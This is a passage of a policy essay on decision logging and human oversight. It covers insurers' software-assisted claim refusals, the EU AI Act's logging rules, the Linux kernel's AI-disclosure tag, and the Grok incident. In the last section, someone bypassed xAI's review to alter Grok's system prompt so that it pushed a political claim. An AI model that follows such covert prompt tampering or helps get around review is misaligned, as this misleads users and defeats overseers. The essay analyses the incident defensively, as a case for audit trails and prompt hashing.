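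Category E is relevant because instructions and penalties can leave a reviewer with no real freedom to disagree. Records of those instructions and penalties are hard to search. According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth keeps personnel records in at least three systems, and they do not include managers' notes. If the case log had paired each predicted discharge date with the date payment ended, the plaintiffs could have tested the alleged 1% target without using personnel files.

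The plaintiffs can question the people named in category G. But the proposed class goes back to November 2019, and few doctors will remember one patient's file after seven years. Doctors can still describe the usual practice, which is useful in a case about a pattern, but the plaintiffs would need a record from the day of the refusal to show what happened to one patient.

### Beyond a name and a time

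Imagine another claim for a vitamin D test, which reaches a medical director with the software's recommendation to refuse it. A useful record of her review could look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information displayed | Procedure code, diagnosis code, summary of the coverage policy, link to the patient's file |
| Documents opened | Full coverage policy, 10:14:06; patient's file not opened |
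| Software's recommendation | Refuse, because the diagnosis is not on the list for this test |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted unchanged at 10:14:31, together with 49 other claims |
| Reviewer's qualification | Physician licensed in Maryland, trained in paediatrics |
| Criteria in force | Vitamin D policy, edition 7; code list, edition 31 |

These entries show that the director refused 50 claims 25 seconds after opening the policy, and that she never opened this patient's file. A record with only her name and the time, 10:14:31, would look the same as the record of a careful review.

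A log needs separate entries for what the screen showed and which documents the reviewer opened, because responsibility for a missed fact depends on both. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. If the screen left out something important, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed it, but a doctor has more to explain if the screen offered the medical record and she didn't open it.

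The log should record the software's recommendation alongside the reviewer's action. On its own, a final entry of "refused" could mean that the doctor agreed with the software or that she overruled a recommendation to pay. Over thousands of cases, the two entries also show how often each reviewer disagrees with the software. If a reviewer never disagrees, an auditor has reason to check a sample of her cases for rubber-stamping, although the software may have been right each time. The reviewer could also note her reasons, although people's explanations of their own decisions are not always reliable.

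Recording the reviewer's qualification and the edition of the criteria helps someone run the case again, as recording the model version does for an agent. Nobody can rerun a doctor's original review exactly, so the nearest substitute is to give the same file to another doctor with the same qualification and the same rules, and see whether she reaches the same decision. This test is looser than rerunning a model because two doctors can disagree.

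Whether a review was lawful can also depend on the reviewer's qualifications. The California law that the patients invoke against Cigna requires a licensed physician competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case. A paediatrician who is well qualified to assess a child's asthma treatment may be poorly qualified to assess an epidural injection for an adult's back. The record should hold the reviewer's licence and specialty as they stood on the day of the review, because a licence can lapse and a person can change jobs.

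The edition of the criteria matters because a rule change can reverse a decision even when the patient and doctor are the same. In 2014 Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. It then considered adding the test to the PxDx list, and did so. According to an internal presentation described by ProPublica, the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Someone reviewing an old refusal under the current list could therefore blame the doctor for a decision that the earlier list had dictated, or miss a mistake that a later edition had corrected.

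### Laws that require a human review

Medscape reported in 2023 that federal rules bar Medicare Advantage insurers from relying on an algorithm instead of a patient's individual circumstances, and require a physician to review any refusal on medical grounds.

Several states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals to decide medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually. The director must exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

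Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing body of such laws, which put pressure on insurers to show that AI supports human judgment rather than replacing it. California lets its regulators inspect the software, which would help them find out what it recommended, but neither the California nor the Arizona law requires a log of the documents the reviewer opened or the time spent on each case. An Arizona director who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds would probably break the law, but the regulator would have to rely on whatever the insurer had chosen to record.

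The same problem arises in a Medicare pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The federal agency that runs Medicare says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

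The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the scheme has produced inappropriately high refusal rates. Mondaq reports that the group sued the agency in March 2026 for failing to answer a request for records on the scheme's design, safeguards and performance. The agency's assurance may be accurate, but patients can't check it without evidence of what the clinicians do. The agency could start by publishing how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation and how long their reviews take.

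### Attention, gaming and surveillance

Time on screen can show that a doctor didn't read a file, but it can't prove that she did. Two seconds is too short to read 40 pages, but a file open for 20 minutes may have been left open while she made coffee. An auditor should therefore compare the time with the task. An expert might need only three seconds to see that a bill lacks a diagnosis code, but would need longer to judge whether a 91-year-old can safely go home.

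The list of opened documents avoids part of this difficulty. If the reviewer's decision depended on an X-ray report that she never opened, her reading speed is irrelevant. But the list does not show that she understood the documents she did open.

Reviewers can also game these measures. If an insurer required 60 seconds per claim, reviewers could open a batch and wait. If it counted opened files, they could click through every file without reading it. ProPublica reported that Cigna's monthly scorecards counted cases handled, and doctors who know their employer tracks their output have a reason to work faster. An insurer could reduce gaming by not using the log as a performance target. It could also have a second doctor redo a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision, or occasionally insert a test claim with a plainly wrong recommendation. A reviewer who accepts that recommendation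 gives stronger evidence of careless review than a short review time does.

Reversals on appeal are a weaker check than a random sample of refusals, which would include patients who paid the bill without appealing. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so most mistakes would never reach a second doctor.

The objection that such logging is workplace surveillance is partly right. A log that times a doctor's every action can expose her to discipline for slow work, and courts can order her employer to hand it over. UnitedHealth cited its employees' privacy in opposing the request for disciplinary records, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota agreed that the plaintiffs had not justified access to every employee's records. But insurers already monitor their reviewers, as Cigna's scorecards show. An employer that counts how many claims a doctor closes but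 doesn't record what she read is monitoring her in a way that gives the patient no evidence.

A narrower log would record only events that belong to the case, such as opening a document, receiving a recommendation and changing it. It would leave out keystrokes, webcam images and everything the doctor does between cases. The insurer could keep these entries with the claim rather than in the doctor's personnel file, and let managers see them only after a complaint or as part of a random audit. The Minnesota order applies a similar limit by requiring reviewers' names for 300 patients rather than for the whole class. The log would also let a careful doctor prove years later that she had opened the file.

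## The EU AI Act: naming the people who verify a result

A court had to order UnitedHealth to name the employees behind its refusals to 300 patients. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require only face recognition and other remote biometric identification systems to record such names automatically. Other high-risk systems must also produce logs, but the Act does not list what those logs must contain.

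The Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (April 2026) also gives the examples of agents that score credit applications, filter CVs, price insurance or triage emergency calls. The loan agent would therefore be high-risk if the bank were in the EU. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but the bank would struggle to argue that this applies to the loan agent, because the officer approved its recommendation in under two minutes.

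### What Article 12 requires

The full text is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online guide to the Act. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so notes that staff write up afterwards are not enough. The logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
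- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after the sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

All three purposes concern the system as a product that may develop faults. A log of crashes, error rates and software updates would largely serve them, but it would not show why the bank refused one applicant in March.

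Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Their logs must record at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list has no field for identifying the software, whereas the EU's trading records have a field that accepts either a person or an algorithm.

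### Two people for each match

The record names the people who verify a match because the European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two people to verify and confirm it separately before a deployer acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

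Neither text defines "separately". A strict reading would require each person to compare the photographs without knowing the other's answer. A looser reading would let a supervisor see that a colleague had already confirmed the match before clicking "confirm" as well. The second check adds little if the supervisor defers to the colleague, and the log would contain the same two names whether or not that happened.

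The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Article 12 contains no such exception, so the software must still be able to record who verified a match. However, an exempt police force might have no names or only one to enter.

When police search existing footage, the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to document each use of the system in the case file and show that record to the supervisory authorities on request, leaving out sensitive operational data. To search for a particular suspect, they also need authorisation from a court or comparable authority within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. The case file may therefore include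 who authorised a search and why, which the system's log does not have to include.

### One match through the four fields

Suppose that a football stadium may lawfully use face recognition and installs a system first sold in January 2028. On 4 March, cameras at the gates compare each arriving face with photographs of banned supporters. The system reports a match for a man at gate 7. Two security employees, Lena Vogt and Marc Petit, confirm it, and the stewards turn him away. The minimum log would be:

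| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period of use | 4 March 2028, 17:30:00 to 20:15:00 |
| Reference database | Stadium ban list |
| Input that led to the match | Camera image of the man's face |
| People who verified the result | Lena Vogt, Marc Petit |

In June the man complains that no club has ever banned him. The log gives an investigator the image and two people to question, which is more than van Terheyden had when he received Cigna's letters. But several details that she would need are not on the list:

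- **The matching photograph.** Article 12 asks for the database but not for the entry in it that resembled the man. If the club has updated the list since March, the investigator may not be able to find that photograph.
- **The match score.** This number expresses how similar the system found the two faces. The system reports a match when the score passes a threshold, so a club that lowered the threshold that morning would have received more false matches.
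- **The software version.** Without it, the investigator cannot be sure of rerunning the comparison on the same program.
- **The time of the match.** The period of use may cover a whole evening. It is more informative when police search a database for one photograph, because the search may take only seconds.
- **The verifiers' answers and reasons.** The field identifies the people involved but not what each of them saw or decided. If Petit had rejected the match and the stewards had acted anyway, in breach of Article 14, the four entries would be the same.

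The list also leaves out faces that produced no match. This protects thousands of ordinary supporters, but nobody can tell from the log how many banned people the system missed.

A careful supplier would record most of the missing details anyway. The general part of Article 12 encourages this, since a log without the software version is unlikely to reveal a substantial modification. But the man at gate 7 cannot count on the log including his match score.

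### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change the period. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

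If the stadium runs the software on its own servers, it controls the logs and must keep them. If the software runs in the supplier's data centre, the duty to keep the logs may fall mainly on the supplier. A loan agent can use a language model supplied by a company other than the lending system's provider. The Act's amended Article 25 requires the provider and the model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider should use this agreement to obtain the model's inputs and outputs before the model supplier deletes them.

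The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a dispute. An employer that rejected an applicant's CV in March could delete the log in September if it considered the minimum sufficient, and an applicant who complained in November would find it gone. By contrast, a US lender must keep the file on a refused loan for 25 months. The EU employer must at least tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, so they know to ask about it in time.

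### The postponed dates

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal nine days earlier, postponed them. The rules on high-risk systems now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including face recognition, credit scoring and recruitment
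- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 unchanged. Legislators chose the delay because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

Some older systems will not have to comply even then. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the first sale of its type and model, so a stadium could buy a system in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and have no duty under the Act to keep its logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

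Someone investigating a decision from 2028 will therefore have to find out when the system first went on sale and what has changed since. For an agent, the answer may be unclear, because a supplier that replaces the underlying model has arguably changed the design but may call this a routine update.

### Two standards for the details

Two technical standards are meant to explain how to comply with Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft from CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that the European Commission asked to support the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law.

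CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft text of ISO/IEC 24970, groups the events that trigger a log entry under three headings. In the loan case they might look like this:

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | A user's request, its outcome, a software error, an unusual input | The officer asks for a recommendation and the agent answers "refuse" |
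| Automated monitoring | Signs of bias, an attack, or a model whose performance is drifting | A monitoring program detects a sudden rise in refusals |
| Human oversight | A person's intervention | The officer changes "refuse" to "approve" |

An entry can contain a timestamp, the source of the event, the type of event, the data and a severity level. For the officer's change, the entry might read "14:03:20, loan officer 52, user override, refuse changed to approve, normal priority".

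VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists the required information as mainly error codes, their severity and the steps the system took to recover. Logs should also include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This list would help an engineer looking for a fault more than a customer disputing a decision, and the privacy condition could keep the reviewer's name out of the log.

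### How the drafts record human intervention

In the international draft, a controller is an authorised human "or another external agent" that steps in to correct a system. If an entry records that a controller overrode a recommendation, the controller could therefore be the loan officer or a second program. The source field can show which it was, but only if the provider uses identifiers that distinguish people from software.

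A log of overrides would also miss agreement, the most common human action. If Cigna's system had logged only overrides, it might have had no entry for the refusals its doctors signed in batches. Under the draft, a log can include decisions made with human involvement, such as approving a transaction, so a provider may record approvals. An investigator would need them with their timestamps.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. If the stewards acted on a match before the second person had checked it, the system could therefore log the missing check. The draft also has a clause on each of Article 12's four fields for biometric systems. It defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a single entry could cover the whole evening at the stadium.

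For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require the log to name the person who oversees them, although Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone competent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. IAPP says the evidence should be a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the conditions for intervening, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, invited comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

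### Where the standards stand

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Neither logging standard has reached that point.

The international standard is closer to completion. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as under publication, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Under a temporary measure from CEN and CENELEC (2025), an AI standard that gets a positive response at this stage can skip its final vote, and any comments are then held for the next edition. So an objection that the log lacks an important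 field could come too late for the first edition.

A related standard on quality management was adopted in July 2026 and took legal effect about three months later, in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. At the same pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would take effect around the end of August, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Many providers will have to design their logs before then.

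### Should the law fix the fields?

The strongest reason for leaving the fields open is the variety of high-risk systems. The European draft's examples of events include a change in a temperature reading, a device switching off and a fall in the accuracy of predictions. A form that suited all of these would record very little about a loan. The international draft adds that developers cannot fully know what they need to log until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

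A fixed list can also become outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before companies widely used language models as agents. A list from that year would probably have lacked fields for system prompts and tool calls. Under the open wording, a provider can add both without waiting for a new law.

Two companies can follow the same article and still produce records that nobody can compare. One bank might keep everything its agent read, while another keeps only the recommendation and a score. Each could argue that its log served the three purposes. An investigator looking for discrimination across both banks would lack the common fields that made the Apple Card analysis possible. EU trading records avoid this problem because the decision field means the same thing at every firm.

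The definitions in the European draft make the problem worse for individuals. The draft describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to check that the system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. That check serves an authority or the provider. A log could support it without explaining a refusal to the applicant, because a system can work as intended and still misread a credit report.

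The drafts reduce the difficulty in two ways. The international draft requires a provider to document the structure of its logs and justify its choice of events and the precision of its timestamps, so an investigator can learn to read each company's records. The European draft bases the retention period on the possible harm. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But documentation cannot replace a field that nobody recorded, and a company may not regard a refused loan or a rejected CV as irreversible harm.

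The Help Net Security article makes a related criticism, that the Act does not explicitly require tamper-evident records. Its author is developing a tool for signing logs and so has an interest in the matter, which does not make the criticism wrong. However, signing a log would not add a missing match score.

A short common list would be a reasonable compromise for systems that make or recommend decisions about people. It could require the exact system version, the time of the decision, the recommendation, the name of any reviewer, and whether the reviewer accepted or changed the result. Everything else could vary by sector. These fields would not burden a bank or an employer much more than the four biometric fields burden a stadium. The European Commission could recommend the list without another amendment to the Act by including it in the guidelines it has to write on applying Article 12.

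## The Linux kernel: human sign-off and the model-version tag

For part of 2026, Linux kernel developers asked contributors to name both the person responsible for a change and any AI model that helped write it. They always got the person's name because they accept no change without one. Most contributors who used AI apparently left out the model, and in October the project decided to stop asking for it.

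Contributors to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email patches, or proposed code changes, to the maintainer of the relevant part. If the maintainer accepts a patch, it moves up, sometimes through several more maintainers, to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. It then becomes a commit, an entry in the project's history that holds the altered lines and a message explaining them.

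### What the sign-off certifies

Each commit message ends with at least one line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and an email address. Torvalds said in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches* that the aim was to track who did what as a patch passed through several layers of maintainers.

The signer certifies a short legal statement, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). According to *Sign your work*, a copy of the kernel's instructions, the signer confirms that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open-source code. They also agree that the project may keep the record, including their name, indefinitely. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, says that code without a proper sign-off cannot enter the main version of the kernel.

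The DCO concerns the right to submit code, so a developer could truthfully sign off on a patch she did not understand. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* goes further and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code, for checking that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and for the contribution as a whole. Nobody could hold an AI agent to a sign-off, and the document forbids agents to add one because only a human can legally certify the DCO.

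A sign-off still doesn't prove that the person read the code, just as a medical director's name on a Cigna letter didn't prove that she had read the file. The kernel's main protection is that maintainers review patches in public and can question the person who sent them.

### The tag as first adopted

Corbet (2025), writing on the Linux news site LWN, traces the argument over disclosure to a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who had used a language model to generate a patch. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, the model wrote all of the code and its description, and the patch slowed the kernel in some respect despite review and testing. Torvalds admitted that reviewers had not examined the patch properly, partly because it had no AI label.

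Levin then wrote the policy. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* dates his text to December 2025, and Torvalds merged it in February 2026, in time for Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to write down the rules but had not committed to enforcing them.

The policy asked for an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. The end of a commit message might look like this:

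```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ines Moreau <ines@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Karl Lindt <karl@example.org>
```

The Assisted-by line is the documentation's example, and the two people are invented. Moreau sent the patch, and Lindt is the maintainer who accepted it. Coccinelle and Sparse are programs that analyse code. The lines don't show what Moreau asked the model to do, which parts it wrote or what she checked afterwards. The model name may also be too vague, since "claude-3-opus" doesn't include a release date and could be an alias.

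The tag could also overstate AI involvement. In July 2026, Lehnen (2026) posted a patch that removed unused code from a graphics driver and tagged it "Claude:claude-fable-5". He explained in his message that he had used the model to translate his comments and description from German. Anyone searching for the tag alone would have grouped his patch with code written by a model.

The project did little to enforce disclosure. Levin (2026) changed checkpatch, a script that looks for faults in patches, to warn about badly formatted tags. The check only required text on both sides of a colon, so "Robot:unknown" would have passed, and it could not detect a missing tag. Disclosure was already compulsory when Corbet noted, in a documentation patch, that the main instructions for submitting patches did not mention it.

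### The dispute in July

On 1 July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model names with "LLM" (large language model). In an email headed *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, he complained that the kernel's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies and asked what anyone would do with the information. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group ignored it.

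Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied ten minutes later that he remembered two purposes from the earlier discussions. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, the project could find the commits that the ruling might affect. It could also find a model's commits if that model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether either search would prove useful. He had counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

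The next day Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed dropping it, because the data was "flawed at best" and nobody had a clear use for it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected. He wanted to know that a patch involved a language model so that he could review it accordingly. He didn't care what the tag said, and told contributors they could make up a name. He also noted that some companies refused to let the model's name appear. Theodore Ts'o, whom Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted in a reply, added that some developers might be using unreleased models with confidential names.

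Knowing what the model did helps a reviewer more than knowing its name. A maintainer might check generated code line by line but worry less about a translated comment. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, suggested a tag ending with a note such as "generate some test cases" (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). Konstantin Ryabitsev had already set up his agent to add "design, codegen, tests" to the tag automatically.

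Corbet put Brauner's shorter tag on a development branch on 22 July but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He had also learned that at least one maintainer was deleting Assisted-by lines before accepting patches, so even an honest declaration could be lost. By 7 September, the Linux kernel documentation specified only "Assisted-by: LLM" and any analysis tools. The rule on sign-offs had not changed.

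### The decision to remove it

On 8 October 2026, the roughly 30 kernel developers at the annual, invitation-only Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to deprecate the tag. According to LWN figures relayed by the Linux news site Linux Stans (2026), 1,884 of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release had the tag, or about 10%, excluding commits that only merge other work. The share had roughly doubled since Corbet's count, but the tag could not show whether people were using more AI or had become more honest about using it.

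At the meeting, Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that 90% of contributors now used language models. Some had never read the rule, while others didn't disclose their use because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but most attendees did not.

Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement the next day. Linuxiac reported on 16 October that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal and that the separate rules on generated content would stay.

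The decision to drop the tag requirement is clear, but it remains unconfirmed whether Torvalds has merged the patch that carries it out. Some coverage treated the change as complete, including Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). But Linuxiac said the project had not yet merged the patch, and on 17 October Linux Stans still described the merge as a future event. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* said the removal seemed certain to proceed. The next merge window closed on 1 November with the first test release of Linux 7.4. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* counts the 19,671 commits that went in but does not mention the tag.

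### What a search would have found

If a court ruled in 2028 that a certain model had reproduced someone else's code, the kernel's developers could search for the model's name and find the tagged commits from early 2026. They could not conclude that the untagged commits were safe. Even if language models had helped with only half of the changesets in Linux 7.3, about four in five of the assisted changesets would have had no tag.

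Tags are also unlikely to be missing at random. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* reports that Torvalds argued in January that people who send carelessly generated work, or "slop", would not label it. A search for the tag would therefore find the work of conscientious contributors and miss much of the code most in need of checking. This would also distort any comparison of security flaws between models, because each model's record would leave out its careless users.

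The shorter tag had made both of Corbet's searches impossible for new commits before the summit met. "Assisted-by: LLM" could then only help a reviewer decide how closely to look at a patch, and it did that badly as long as most people left it out. Removing it therefore weakened the audit trail very little. It is harder to say whether the project should have enforced the original tag, because maintainers receive patches written on thousands of private computers and cannot reliably tell which patches a model wrote.

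### When a responsible person is enough

When Levin's patch turned out to be faulty, other developers criticised Levin. The sign-off established who was responsible, so nobody needed the model-version tag for that. Torvalds said more generally in October that he expects people to "understand what they are doing" whatever tools they use. He sees no need for a rule about the tools if a named person has reviewed the code and accepts responsibility for it.

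The argument is strong for most faults in a patch, because the patch contains everything that will run, and replacing the model later does not change the code. A maintainer can read, test and correct the patch without knowing who or what wrote it.

Sign-off is weaker for faults that the code doesn't reveal. Moreau may not know that a model copied a function from a company's private software, and reading the function won't tell her. Her sign-off makes her answerable for the copying but doesn't help anyone find other patches with the same problem. To find them, the project would have to email thousands of contributors and ask which model they had used two years earlier.

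A lender is in a worse position than the kernel project. Suppose the bank's agent misread the applicant's credit report because its model tends to treat settled debts as unpaid. The officer who approved the refusal is responsible for that one case. To find the other affected applicants and correct their files, the bank needs a list of every recommendation the same model version produced, and these will be spread across many officers. The officer's review was also hurried and much lighter than a good kernel review.

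### Recording the version automatically

The kernel project could not see which tools its contributors used, but an organisation that runs an agent itself can record the model version without asking anyone. Syzbot, which tests the kernel by feeding it unusual inputs, already does this. On the day Brauner proposed removing model names, syzbot had an AI agent examine his patch. Syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) records the model's name, the time, the agent's instructions, the text of the patch, the agent's stated reasoning and its conclusion that the patch was not worth testing with such inputs, which was sensible because the patch changed only documentation. The system that called the model also wrote the log, so no developer had to remember to add a line.

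A bank can do the same by having the scaffolding around its loan agent save the model version that the provider reports with each answer. Employees have no reason to hide the version, and the main objections from the kernel dispute mostly don't apply, because a private log doesn't advertise anything and can hold the name of an unreleased model. Version records mattered in the incidents with Grok and Claude. They take almost no effort to keep, and nobody can know beforehand whether they will be needed.

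Automatic capture only covers the systems that an organisation controls. If a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot on her own phone, the bank's log will be as incomplete as the kernel's history. The provider may also report only an alias for the model. A software company whose programmers choose their own assistants has much the same problem as the kernel, unless it sends all their requests through one server. Even then, the server would show that a programmer had used a model, but not which of the model's lines ended up in a later commit. The company would need to store a session identifier with the commit.

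Ryabitsev's agent writes its own tag, which helps when contributors forget to add one, but they can still delete the line before sending the patch.

### Pinchart's case for keeping disclosure

Pinchart opposed removing the requirement without a replacement. As Linux Stans reports, he argued that a rule is useful for telling contributors what the project expects, even if some people ignore it or cheat. The kernel had always had such people and had always rejected their work. He also feared that contributors would resist when a maintainer asked whether they had used AI. Lorenzo Stoakes had made a related point in January, when he wanted a written policy that maintainers could cite when rejecting a patch.

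Torvalds replied that he would not make "stupid rules" against using tools, and joked that the project might as well ban compilers and text editors. This is an objection to banning AI, which a disclosure rule would not do, so it leaves most of Pinchart's argument unanswered. Pinchart's reason for wanting disclosure also doesn't depend on complete data. In July he had said that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, so he needed it in readable form when the patch arrived.

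Summit participants suggested explaining how patches were made in the cover letter, the email that introduces a patch series. Torvalds did something similar that month in the description of a series that speeds up reading files. He said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had done the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction. Reviewers later found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations run. His note gave them a better idea of what to check than "Assisted-by: LLM" would have.

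A cover letter is less useful for a search years later, because each author will word it differently and it does not automatically become part of the commit history, though mailing-list archives keep it. An organisation with its own agents can have its software record the model version and prompt the person signing off to write a sentence on what the agent did and what she checked. The kernel project can realistically ask only for that sentence, and Pinchart is right that it should keep asking for it.

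## Grok and Claude: recording the prompt, the model and the serving setup

A company can record the correct model name with every answer and still be unable to explain a bad one. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. That August and September, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic traced the problem to the software and servers that run the models, and neither company blamed a new model.

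### The change to Grok's prompt

Users of X, the social network then owned by xAI, could ask Grok questions by mentioning it in a post, and it replied publicly. On 14 May, one user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a baseball player's salary. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, both got replies that brought up white South African farmers.

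xAI posted an explanation late the next day, which VentureBeat quotes at length. At about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May, someone had modified the bot's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got around the review that xAI required for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

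Even the time is uncertain by an hour. California was on daylight saving time, so 3:15 "PST" is 11:15 UTC if taken literally and 10:15 UTC if xAI meant local time. xAI's statement also omits when it restored the earlier prompt, so outsiders cannot list the replies Grok produced under the altered one. Many of those replies may also be gone. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that X appeared to delete them systematically.

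xAI did not publish the altered wording or explain how the change got past the review. It also did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo noticed that the company strongly implied an insider had done it without plainly saying so. CNN reported that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", but the phrase in its story comes from a reply that Grok wrote under xAI's post. A language model could produce that sentence from the post alone, so it is not evidence of who made the change. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed the employee and whether it would name them, and got no answer before publication. The public therefore can't tell whether the person acted alone or on someone's instructions.

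A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI blaming "an ex-OpenAI employee" who had not yet absorbed the company's culture. xAI had therefore known for three months that one person could change the prompt without asking anyone.

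A record of approvals would not have caught the May change, because the change never went through approval. The software that sends the prompt to the model has to keep its own record of what it sent. With each reply, it could save a hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if even one character of the prompt changes. If xAI had compared these hashes with those of its approved prompts, it could have been alerted at 3:15 a.m., before users noticed anything.

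### What published prompts can prove

xAI now publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where developers store code together with its history of changes. This lets outsiders see exactly which lines changed and when the published copy changed. On 15 July 2025, for example, the software developer Simon Willison could point to a new line telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on Musk's stated beliefs.

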